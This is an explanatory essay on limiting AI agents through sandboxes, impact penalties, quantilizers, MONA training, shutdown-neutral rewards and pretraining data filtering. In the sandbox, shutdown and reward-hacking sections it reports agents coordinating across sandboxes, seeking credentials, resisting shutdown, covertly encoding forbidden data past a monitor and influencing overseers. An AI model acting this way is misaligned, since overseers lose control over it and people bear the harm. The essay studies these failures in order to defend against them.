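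Two agents in separate sandboxes are not really isolated if both can read and write to the same place, and checking each sandbox individually would not reveal the connection. Green, quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), reports that separately sandboxed agents left each other instructions through a shared service, and that the instructions changed what the recipients did. Green warns that ordinary personal agents could do the same through email, Slack or shared documents.

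The dispute also tends to overlook the model's willingness to cross a boundary. Anthropic blamed its incidents partly on poor operational security, but also on two faults in the model: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In a later simulation, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions much less often than the earlier Mythos 5, though still at rates Anthropic found concerning. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so they might behave differently in a real system.

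*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) tested Claude models in deliberately weakened sandboxes and found that simple measures, such as telling a model what its boundaries were, reduced how often it reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%. Such measures are easy and worth taking, but they only change what the model tends to do, so a sandbox is still needed for the cases in which it acts differently.

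### What isolation costs

The safest of Anthropic's designs, a temporary container, is also the least useful for many jobs, because an agent inside it can't continue a project from one week to the next or use a program installed on the user's computer. Each connection that restores some of this usefulness also gives the agent a way to reach outside the container.

Hardware can force a similar compromise. *Steerability via constraints* (2026) describes a system for coding agents that normally uses a virtual machine but switches to a weaker container when the user and the agent both need the computer's graphics processor, because sharing it with a virtual machine would have been too cumbersome. The system protects the original code well because the agent can read and copy it but can't write anything back. The user therefore has to fetch the agent's changes by hand.

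A sandbox also hides the agent's activity from security staff. Many companies install software on employees' computers to monitor for suspicious programs. When Claude Cowork runs in its virtual machine, it shows up in that software as one large process, because the isolation that protects the computer from the agent also blocks the software from inspecting what runs inside.

Anthropic lets administrators retrieve activity logs after an incident, which helps them investigate it but not stop it while it is happening. A company could instead put monitoring software inside the virtual machine, but the agent might interfere with that software, which would also be one more component for it to attack. A monitor at the boundary avoids that problem, but it detects only what enters or leaves the virtual machine and may miss an agent that is corrupting files inside.

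Setting up a sandbox takes time, and many users don't do it. Prasakis surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used coding agents, and found that fewer than 40% of those 68 ran their agents in a sandbox. Setup and file sharing were among the obstacles. The respondents came mostly from Prasakis's own professional and university circles, so the figure may not apply to developers in general. It may be too high, since people who know someone building a sandbox are probably more likely than most to use one.

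### Harm that needs no escape

A sandbox controls what a program can access, but much of an agent's influence comes from what people do with its work. Suppose the office agent misreads the cleaning contract and tells the manager that the firm can cancel without notice. The manager cancels, and the contractor sues. The agent could have given the same advice from a disconnected computer. Armstrong and colleagues' boxed AI is the most extreme case of this problem, because it produces only answers.

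Code is a more direct route out of the sandbox, because the user may run it elsewhere with far more access than the agent had. A payroll program might pass its tests and still contain a flaw that exposes every employee's salary once it goes live. Code can also run without the user knowingly starting it. *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran* (Miner, 2026) describes security research in which an agent wrote a file inside its sandbox and a trusted program outside later ran it.

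The firm can reduce this risk by treating everything the agent produces as untrusted. It can test new code in a second sandbox and have someone review it before it reaches a real system. Both checks can miss problems, because code may behave differently with real data, and a reviewer who receives 5,000 new lines a day won't read them all carefully.

A sandbox also can't stop an agent from misusing its permitted access. CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, gives the example of a gym-booking agent whose operators limited which service it could call but not whose reservations it could act on, so it could reach another member's booking as easily as the user's own. The booking system needed to check whose reservation the agent was trying to change, because a stronger virtual machine would not have restricted that access.

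The same is true of files. If the manager connects the folder of client records for the office agent to tidy, the agent can overwrite the records without crossing any boundary. The virtual machine protects the rest of the computer, but the client records may be the most valuable files on it. Connecting a copy instead would help, as it does with the customer database.

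## Can an agent's objective be constrained so that it does not go too far?

An agent with permission to change client records can ruin them without leaving its sandbox. Whether it does depends partly on its objective, which is whatever its instructions and training lead it to pursue. An objective that covered everything people care about would make other limits less necessary, but nobody knows how to write one. A more modest approach is to accept that the objective is incomplete and limit how far the agent pursues it.

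### Why a harmless goal can lead to harm

Suppose the manager tells the office agent to pay every invoice on time. The agent would be more likely to succeed if it had a second bank credential, in case the first one expires, and if nobody shut it down. Getting the credential and avoiding shutdown are instrumental subgoals, which an agent adopts because they help it achieve another goal. Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that a few such subgoals, including self-preservation and acquiring resources, help with so many goals that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them.

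Making an agent's goal smaller doesn't remove its incentive to acquire more access. If the agent has one invoice to pay and a 99% chance of succeeding, a second credential might raise that to 99.9%. If paying the invoice is its only objective, the agent has a reason to take the credential, however small the gain, because the objective includes no penalty for taking it.

Side effects have the same cause. In a mild example from *LCO* (2026), language models repeatedly rewrote tweets to get more engagement, and the tweets became more toxic in 50–80% of the runs. The models' only goal was engagement, and they weren't penalized for toxicity. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a far more extreme case, in which an AI system told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives tumors to every living person because that is the fastest way to run the trials.

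Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power would help with many goals but argues that this doesn't show agents will pursue it, still less that they will pursue it until they permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many goals too, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law also matter. When Thorstad gave GPT-4o the cancer goal and asked whether it would infect everyone, the model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

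But a model's answer to a question is weak evidence of what an agent will do ten hours into a task. During one of the 2026 test incidents, Claude Mythos 5 needed a phone number to register an email address. According to Anthropic, it tried to use credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. Anthropic found no sign of a goal beyond the security exercise the model had been given. Thorstad's objection still applies to predictions of world domination, but an agent needs much less power to ruin a firm.

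### Penalizing impact

Nobody can list every side effect in advance. Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed a way around this in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020). Many side effects change what an agent could still achieve afterward, so the designer picks *N* extra goals, which can be random, and the agent learns how well it could pursue each one. It then loses reward for any action that changes those abilities:

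R′(*s*, *a*) = R(*s*, *a*) − (λ/*N*) Σ |Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) − Qᵢ(*s*, no-op)|

R is the ordinary reward for taking action *a* in state *s*. Qᵢ measures how well the agent could pursue extra goal *i* after that action, "no-op" means doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the office agent has to free up space on the file server. Its two extra goals are finding an old contract and preparing a tax return, and each has a value of 8 if the agent does nothing. With λ at 1, its options might look like this:

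| Action | Reward | Extra goals afterward | Penalty | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 0 | 8 and 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Delete duplicate files | 6 | 8 and 7 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Delete the archive | 10 | 0 and 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Take the administrator's password and clear space on every computer | 9 | 15 and 16 | 7.5 | 1.5 |

The penalty makes the agent delete the duplicates instead of the archive. Taking the password scores badly because the formula uses absolute values, so it penalizes a gain in ability as much as a loss. The penalty therefore discourages gathering power as well as destroying things.

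When λ is below about 0.6, the agent still deletes the archive, and when λ is above 12, it does nothing. A cautious designer would start with a high value and lower it until the agent did something useful.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested the method in SafeLife, a set of puzzles on large grids where patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. The agent earned reward for creating or removing certain patterns, and the researchers measured how much it disturbed the others. They reported that the method needed only one randomly generated extra goal for the agent to complete its tasks and avoid many side effects, with modest overhead.

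These results are now mostly of historical interest. An agent can learn to estimate Q on a grid, but there is no established way to do this for an agent with a shell and a mailbox. The penalty also measures changes in the agent's own abilities, which is a poor substitute for measuring harm. If the office agent sends the client list to a stranger, it can still find contracts and prepare tax returns as well as before, so the penalty is close to zero. Stuart Armstrong pointed out that the agent could also build a second agent with no penalty and let that one gather power, as long as the first agent's abilities stayed the same. Many current agents can start sub-agents with one tool call.

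*LCO* avoids estimating Q by using a language model to constrain the optimization. With this method, the tweets no longer showed a statistically detectable rise in toxicity, and engagement didn't fall. But the researchers knew to look for toxicity, whereas an impact penalty was originally meant to catch side effects that nobody had thought of.

### Optimizing less hard

An ordinary optimizer picks the action with the highest score. If the score contains errors, the top action is often one that the errors favor. The researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a milder alternative in 2015, the quantilizer, which works as follows:

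1. The designer starts with a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the ways competent clerks would handle the task.
2. The system ranks those actions by score.
3. It chooses at random among the best fraction *q*, keeping their relative probabilities.

Discarding the other actions multiplies the probability of each remaining one by at most 1/*q*. The expected cost therefore can't exceed 1/*q* times the expected cost of the trusted distribution:

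expected cost ≤ (1/*q*) × expected cost of the trusted distribution

Suppose the clerks would bankrupt the firm one time in a million. With *q* at 1%, the quantilizer would do so at most one time in ten thousand. The same limit of 100 times the clerks' rate applies to any kind of harm, including kinds nobody has thought of, so it covers the leaked client list that an impact penalty would miss. However, the agent can do no better than the best clerks.

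A developer can get the same bound by sampling 100 actions from a trusted model and taking the one with the highest score. The system can only choose an action it has drawn, and the chance of drawing a given action at least once in 100 tries is at most 100 times its probability under the trusted model.

The bound applies to one decision, and an agent makes many. If the agent quantilizes at every step, the factors multiply, because a particular sequence of *n* actions can become up to (1/*q*)ⁿ times more likely. Suppose the clerks have a one in a million chance of causing a disaster over the whole task:

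| Steps | Largest increase in probability | Bound on the chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 times | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 times | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 times | 100%, so no protection |

This is the worst case, where the disaster requires a specific sequence of actions and every one of them scores highly. One example might be exporting the client list, attaching it to a message and sending it. If each step could only do harm by itself, the bounds would add up instead, so 100 steps with a bound of 1 in 10,000 each would give a total bound of 1%.

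A designer could keep the overall factor at 100 over 100 steps by setting *q* to about 95.5%, but the agent would then avoid only the worst 4.5% of actions at each step. Choosing among whole plans would also preserve the bound. However, that requires a trusted distribution of whole plans, and an agent usually has to change its plan when it reads the mail.

The main weakness is the trusted distribution. A language model that imitates people is the obvious candidate, but training it to complete tasks changes how likely it is to take each action. Prompt injection is a worse problem, because a false account number in an invoice might raise the model's chance of paying an attacker from one in a million to one in two. The theorem would still be true, but a bound of 100 times one in two is greater than 1, so it would not limit the probability of the payment.

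### Rewarding foresight instead of results

Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and the rewarded ones become more likely. This can lead to reward hacking, where a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want if they understood it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind method for preventing hacks that take several steps. These hacks are hard to detect because an early step can corrupt a later check.

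Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each step to increase the reward for that step plus all the rewards expected later. An agent can therefore learn to do something odd now because it pays off in ten steps' time. MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, drops the later rewards. Instead, an overseer estimates how useful the step will be for the rest of the task:

- ordinary training: reward now + all expected later rewards
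- MONA: reward now + the overseer's approval

An agent trained this way can still carry out long plans, but only if the overseer can see why each step is useful. This training changes what the agent learns to aim for, whereas budgets and expiring sessions only limit how long it can act.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the methods in three experiments. In each, both methods received the same rewards for each step, but later rewards affected the training of earlier steps in only one method.

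| Task | What ordinary training produced | What MONA produced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Tests so simple that bad programs passed them | Lower measured reward, but better programs |
| Remove the nationality from a loan application, then decide using only the rewritten text | Text that secretly conveyed the nationality | About the best decisions possible without the nationality |
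| Push one block into a hole that a camera watches | An agent that blocked the camera and pushed in two | An agent that pushed in one |

In the most worrying experiment, on loan decisions, the researchers invented data in which nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor almost never noticed. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's stayed the same.

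The overseer doesn't need perfect foresight. In the block experiment, researchers added a lot of random noise to the approval and could still find a planning horizon at which the agent did the job without cheating. But the approval must not depend on what actually happens. When the researchers based the approval on how well a frozen model completed the loan task, the agent learned to covertly pass the nationality to that model.

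MONA lowers performance because agents can't learn good plans that no overseer would recognize as good. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that an agent trained with MONA could have learned to play it. They thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring first.

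It also does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognizes each test and prints the expected answer. Designers therefore have to make the steps small enough to judge, and even a single payment may be too large a step. The evidence comes from two-step tasks with an old model and from a toy grid, while current agents may take hundreds of steps. Judging how useful each step is would take a lot of work, and an agent would still benefit from making its steps look more useful than they are.

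### The shutdown problem

If an agent goes too far, people will want to stop it. Nate Soares and colleagues described the shutdown problem in a 2015 paper called *Corrigibility*. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists their four conditions for a corrigible agent:

- It tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off.
- It doesn't manipulate or deceive them.
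- It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break.
- It preserves their ability to correct it as it develops.

A designer might try to meet the first condition by rewarding shutdown. Suppose an agent values finishing its work at 10 and being shut down at 8. It then has a reason to disable its shutdown button. If the designer raises the value of shutdown to 12, the agent has a reason to press the button itself. Only a value of exactly 10 makes it indifferent, and if the work then becomes even slightly more valuable, the agent again has a reason to disable the button.

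Another approach is to make the agent unsure what people want. In the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described in 2017, an agent that wants to satisfy a person's preferences treats a shutdown request as evidence that its plan is bad. But *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that an agent that knows something the person doesn't may avoid shutdown, even if the person is rational and both have the same goals. For example, an agent that knows a file is a duplicate might delete it without asking, because a manager who didn't know would object. Some obvious remedies can make the problem worse. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) extends this approach by adding a shutdown instruction to a game in which an AI system has to satisfy a person's preferences. It requires preferences about shutdown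 to be independent of preferences about the task.

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes agents that have no preference about when they shut down. A trajectory is one possible life of the agent, from start to shutdown. The agent should have preferences between trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley defines preference by behavior, so an agent lacks a preference between two options if it chooses between them at random.

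Lacking a preference between the options is different from valuing them equally. Thornley compares it to a person who has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream. Adding chocolate chips to the mint doesn't create a preference, even though the person always picks mint with chips over plain mint. No set of numerical scores can represent those choices. This lack of preference also avoids the problem of the exact value of 10, because making the longer life a little better doesn't make the agent prefer it.

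Real agents can't choose their length of life with certainty, so Thornley adds further conditions and proves that together they imply a rule called Neutrality+. Roughly, the agent maximizes expected utility but ignores how likely each length is. Suppose an agent earns money for its user, may be switched off at noon or at 5 p.m., and can spend $10 on blocking the switch:

| | Earnings if it stops at noon | Earnings if it stops at 5 p.m. | Chance of lasting until 5 p.m. |
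| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the switch alone | $40 | $100 | 50% |
| Block the switch | $30 | $90 | 90% |

An ordinary optimizer expects $70 if it leaves the switch alone and $84 if it blocks it, so it chooses to block. Under Neutrality+, the agent ignores the last column and adds the two earnings. It gets $140 for leaving the switch alone and $120 for blocking it, so it won't spend the $10 to block it. But if blocking cost nothing, the sums would be equal and the rule would not decide between the two.

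Thornley doesn't require the agent's other goals to be good. Even an agent that only wants to make paperclips would give up nothing to avoid shutdown. Thornley thinks indifference to trajectory length is easier to train than a direct aversion to resisting shutdown, because a computer can measure length, while deciding what counts as resisting takes complicated human judgment. For example, an agent that delays its shutdown by manipulating the user is resisting, but one that delays it by doing good work is not.

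### Training agents not to mind when they stop

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) first tried this on very simple agents in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended it in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* to neural networks that collect coins on small grids and to Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model. Each grid has a button that delays shutdown, which often lets the agent reach a more valuable coin.

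The agent plays the same grid many times without remembering its earlier choices, and its reward for a coin is

reward = λ^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

Here *c* is the value of the coin, *m* is the most the agent could collect in a life of the chosen length, *k* is the number of available lengths, *i* is the number of the current round, and *a* is how often the agent has already chosen this length. Suppose λ is 0.9 and the agent has chosen the long life in the first four rounds. In the fifth, the reward is 0.81 times the usual amount for a long life and 1.23 times for a short one. Since the agent can't remember what it chose, it can't alternate, and its best policy is to choose at random.

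The researchers measured neutrality, which is 1 when the agent chooses between two lengths like a fair coin, and usefulness, the share of the available coin value it collects given the length it chose. These are the results on new test cases (PPO and A2C are standard training algorithms):

| Agent | Usefulness, ordinary reward | Usefulness, new reward | Neutrality, ordinary reward | Neutrality, new reward |
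| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grid agent (PPO) | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Grid agent (A2C) | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.97 |

The new reward clearly made the agents neutral, but it may not have made them safe to shut down. In a further test, the language model could gain a higher expected reward by influencing a human overseer in a way that reduced oversight. It did so 91% of the time after ordinary training and 47% of the time after the new training. Neutrality+ would require it never to do so. Since 47% is close to half, the training may have taught the model to choose at random without teaching it to accept shutdown.

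The usefulness scores also don't reflect the coins an agent loses by choosing a shorter life. If the short life offers a coin worth 2 and the long one a coin worth 4, the neutral agent collects 3 on average, while an ordinary agent always collects 4. Both get the maximum score because the measure compares each life only with others of the same length. Thornley argues that agents following Neutrality+ would lose much less in the wider world, but Cullen and colleagues have yet to test this. Thorstad objects that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax" in lost performance. Thorstad thinks that knowing more about what causes resistance to shutdown, and how common it is, would help people judge whether the loss is justified.

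### Do current agents stop when someone tells them to?

Thorstad's main example is a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown in 88–95% of runs. Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Thorstad concludes that much of the resistance may come from unclear instructions, and notes that no model was doing anything harmful when it resisted.

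In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested clearer requests on a much larger scale. They inserted a request to stop into recordings of coding work and ran 63,000 tests across seven models. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from their operator. They failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one coding benchmark, 3.6% on another (Terminal-Bench 2) and 1.4% in recorded conversations with real developers.

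A model that stops whenever any text tells it to would be easy to sabotage. Biyani and colleagues therefore also ran tests without signatures, including some with false stop requests hidden in files the agents read:

| Model | Didn't stop, with signature check | Didn't stop, without it | Stopped for a hidden false request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
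| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

The first two columns of results are from Terminal-Bench 2. Without a signature, the models that obeyed genuine requests most reliably also tended to obey false ones. The signature helped most models a great deal but didn't solve the problem. In the developer conversations, 61% of failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine.

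Few of the stated reasons suggest a wish to survive. Some were doubts about the request, and others were about finishing the task. After a warning that it had used 95% of its token budget and must stop, Kimi wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". These reasons may not be what caused the behavior, but a narrow focus on the task would be enough to cause it.

A firm shouldn't need the model's cooperation to shut down an office agent. The scaffold can stop calling the model and revoke its credentials, which works however the model responds. Asking the agent to stop is still useful because it lets the agent finish a half-made change safely. Whether the model would resist shutdown matters much more if it can interfere with the scaffold or copy itself elsewhere.

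### The objective on paper and the objective in the model

An agent can pursue something other than what its developer intended, and Bengio and colleagues distinguish two ways this happens. In goal misspecification, the written goal leaves out something important, as Russell's cancer goal does. In goal misgeneralization, the written goal is right, but the model learns a different one that happened to match it during training. Thorstad describes a game-playing agent that earned rewards for opening chests with keys. It learned to value the keys as well, and in a setting with plenty of keys it collected them and ignored the chests.

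Impact penalties, MONA and Thornley's reward all work through training, so the limits they produce are learned. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that although MONA removes the incentive for multi-step hacks, it can't guarantee that the model won't attempt them. A quantilizer is partly an exception, because ordinary software can make the random choice outside the model. However, models would probably still supply the list of actions and their scores.

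According to Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of its test incidents, recklessness and motivated reasoning helped lead Claude to attack real companies, even though nobody had written an objective that told it to. Mythos 5 kept stating that it was in a simulation. But when Anthropic showed separate copies of the model individual tool results without the earlier context, they were much more likely to recognize a real system. Mythos 5's reasoning also led a monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

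Anthropic then built an exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic couldn't find a single root cause in its training, but found that adding more training environments designed for alignment reduced the biased reasoning.

The same month, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its in-house models, a 37-page document meant to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. That is the right instruction for an exercise like Anthropic's, but Microsoft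 had not yet used the draft in training.

Models don't always follow such documents, even when their developers train on them. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models against their developers' published rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored an average of 84% on Anthropic's rules, and GPT-4.1 scored 79% on OpenAI's. Both models are long out of date, and the rules covered matters such as political opinions as well as safety, so the figures don't predict how often a current agent would break a security rule.

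To make Microsoft's rule dependable, developers would first have to make honest reports of failure score better than cheating in training. Suppose a finished task scores 1 point, an honest report of failure scores 0, and a workaround scores 1 if the checker misses it and −1 if the checker catches it. On an impossible task, honesty then scores higher on average only if the checker catches more than half of all workarounds. If an honest report scored half a point, that threshold would fall to a quarter. But the agent would also report failure whenever its best answer had less than an even chance of being right, so it would give up on many tasks it could have done. Training needs a mixture of possible and impossible tasks, and the developer has to know which is which.

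The developer would also have to test the rule on impossible tasks that the model has never seen, preferably ones that don't look like tests. Biyani and colleagues found that external judges were much less likely to recognize a test built from real developer conversations than one built from a benchmark. If a model broke no rules in 3,000 such tasks, its true violation rate would probably be below 0.1%. An agent that met ten impossible tasks a day could still break a rule about every 100 days. The developer would also have to repeat the tests for each new version of the model.

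That may be good enough for rules about formatting a report, but not for rules that protect the firm's bank account. For those, software outside the model should also block the forbidden action. The training would then determine what the agent does once it is blocked. The agent might tell the manager that it can't pay the invoice, or it might look for another way to send the money.

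## Can dangerous knowledge, or the pursuit of goals, be left out of the model?

A model that has learned how to grow a dangerous virus may refuse to explain it, but someone who finds the right wording, or retrains the model, may still get the knowledge out. A model that never learned the subject would have much less to reveal. Similarly, a model with no goals of its own would not need limits on how far it pursues them. Researchers have tested removing knowledge from real models, but removing goals is still mostly a proposal.

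### Before, during or after training

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text. This stage, called pretraining, supplies most of the model's factual knowledge. A developer can try to keep a subject out of the model in three ways:

- Data filtering removes documents about the subject before pretraining begins.
- Knowledge localization lets the model learn the subject but confines it to a small part of the network, which the developer then deletes.
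- Unlearning changes the finished model so that it no longer gives useful answers about the subject.

Unlearning takes little compute because it doesn't require a new model, but an attacker can easily undo it by fine-tuning the model (training it a little further on chosen text). *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers can consistently defeat such safeguards within several hundred steps of fine-tuning. This is probably because unlearning mostly hides knowledge that remains in the network.

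This is a serious problem for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can at least control who fine-tunes it.

### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues wanted to know whether filtering would last longer. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), on 550 billion tokens. One model saw all the data. For the others, the researchers tried to remove text related to biological weapons with a filter that had two stages:

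1. A program searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which another language model had compiled from 24,453 documents about relevant biology. Documents with fewer than two of the terms passed, and these made up more than 90% of the total.
2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labeled examples, read the remaining documents and removed those it scored as dangerous.

Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every pretraining document the blocklist flagged, about 8% of the total.

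The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons. A model can score 46% on the original test by always picking the longest of the four answers, while random guessing would score 25%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. In that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension did not noticeably decline.

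The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the missing biology. The filtered models resisted for the full 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous text. It quickly stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on unrelated Wikipedia articles, as an innocent user might. The filtered models were less resistant to attacks on their internal activations, and these attacks were surprisingly effective on the multiple-choice questions.

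The fine-tuning attack used about 0.06% as much text as the original training and took 17 hours on two processors, which would cost roughly $100 at a rental price of $3 an hour each. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can fine-tune at all can easily run a few thousand more steps. They expect good data to be harder to get, because the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. But that figure includes writing the test questions, so an attacker who needs only the text might pay much less.

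They also tried teaching models false biology, hoping to make the truth harder to learn. This had no clear benefit over filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions.

### Making the subject harder to relearn

Filters make mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the *Deep Ignorance* classifier catches 98% of dangerous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are dangerous. In a collection with a million dangerous documents, the filter would miss 20,000 of them and remove about 1.2 million harmless ones. The missed documents may matter more as models improve, because larger models learn more from a few examples.

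Shilov and colleagues' method, selective gradient masking, tolerates such mistakes better. It reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject:

1. When the model trains on a document labeled dangerous, only the reserved part changes.
2. When it trains on a document labeled safe, the reserved part is off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it.
3. Documents without a confident label can change the whole network.
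4. After training, the developer sets the reserved part to zero.

Unlabeled dangerous documents still tend to change the reserved part of the model most, because that part already handles the subject. In a test on children's stories in English and Spanish, Spanish stood in for the dangerous subject. The researchers left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabeled, and the model learned only as much from them as an ordinary model would from about 1 million.

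They then removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, and measured how much biology text it took to restore the subject:

| Method | Biology tokens needed to catch up with an unfiltered model |
| --- | --- |
| Unlearning (RMU, a widely used method) | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

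Masking matched the strictest filter, and the model kept more of its knowledge of medicine and chemistry. It needed about 5% more computing power to reach the same general ability. It also produces two models from one training run, so a developer could give the version with biology to a vaccine laboratory and the other to everyone else. But the Wikipedia model had only 254 million parameters, about a twenty-seventh the size of the models in *Deep Ignorance*. It was too small for a meaningful test of dangerous abilities, so the researchers measured how well it predicted biology text instead.

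Work in 2026 has made filters more precise and increased the resources needed to relearn what they remove. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens, which can spare the harmless parts of a document. It also found that a developer could restore the missing knowledge fairly efficiently, while an attacker would still need substantial resources to do so.

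*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) does more than filter the training data. Between ordinary training steps on the filtered data, it adds steps that make the model worse at predicting text on the unwanted subject, in this case medicine. To bring a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way up to the level of an unfiltered one, an attacker needed more than 20 times as many tokens of medical research as with filtering alone. An attacker might still be able to afford the extra computing, but may not find 20 times as much good text on a specialized subject.

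Developers' practices are harder to assess. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies mentioned filtering their data but gave no precise details about what they removed or how well the filtering worked. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes filters for sexual content and personal data, but leaves tailored filters for individual harms to future training.

### A search tool brings the knowledge back

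A central weakness of filtering for agents is that a model can use information it never learned if a tool supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions with Claude's help and paired each one with the abstract of a scientific paper that contained the answer. The filtered models performed well. Shilov and colleagues expect the same of their method, since neither method removes a model's ability to read.

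Gaps in a model's knowledge provide less protection the more useful its tools are. A chat model without tools can use only what it learned in training and what the user pastes in, but an agent with a search tool can look up missing facts during a task and save them in a memory file for the next one.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could also find any dangerous passage that a search tool can find, so the model adds little. This is convincing for a single fact, but less so for an agent that can read 200 papers overnight and combine them into a plan. The experiment doesn't show how well a filtered model would combine papers this way, because each answer was in one abstract and the questions were meant to be trivial for a nonexpert who had read it. A model that lacks the background might miss a mistake in a paper or fail to detect that two methods are incompatible. Filtering may therefore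 hinder long projects more than simple lookups, but none of these studies tested that.

Models with circuit breaking resisted answering even when given the right abstract, and combining circuit breaking with filtering gave the best protection overall. But no combination protected against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstracts, which anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do.

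A company that runs the agent itself can also keep dangerous documents out of the search results or, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest, put them in a database that only trusted users' agents can reach. The agent then needs a tool to get the knowledge, and ordinary software can check who is asking. Controlling access this way is much easier than removing the knowledge from a model that has already learned it.

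### Narrow models and general skills

A developer can also avoid teaching a model most subjects. A model trained only on protein sequences can't write a fraudulent email, because it has never learned a human language. It may still be dangerous in its own field, so developers filter the training data for these models too. The data for Evo 2, a genome model, excludes viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The data for ESM3-open, a protein model, excludes a large set of viral proteins.

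*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that little is known about how much filtering helps. Fine-tuning Evo 2 on the genomes excluded from its training data improved some of its dangerous abilities, but there is no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison. The paper also cites experiments on language models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which filtering reduced performance on the unwanted subject more in larger models. It is not known whether biological models follow the same pattern.

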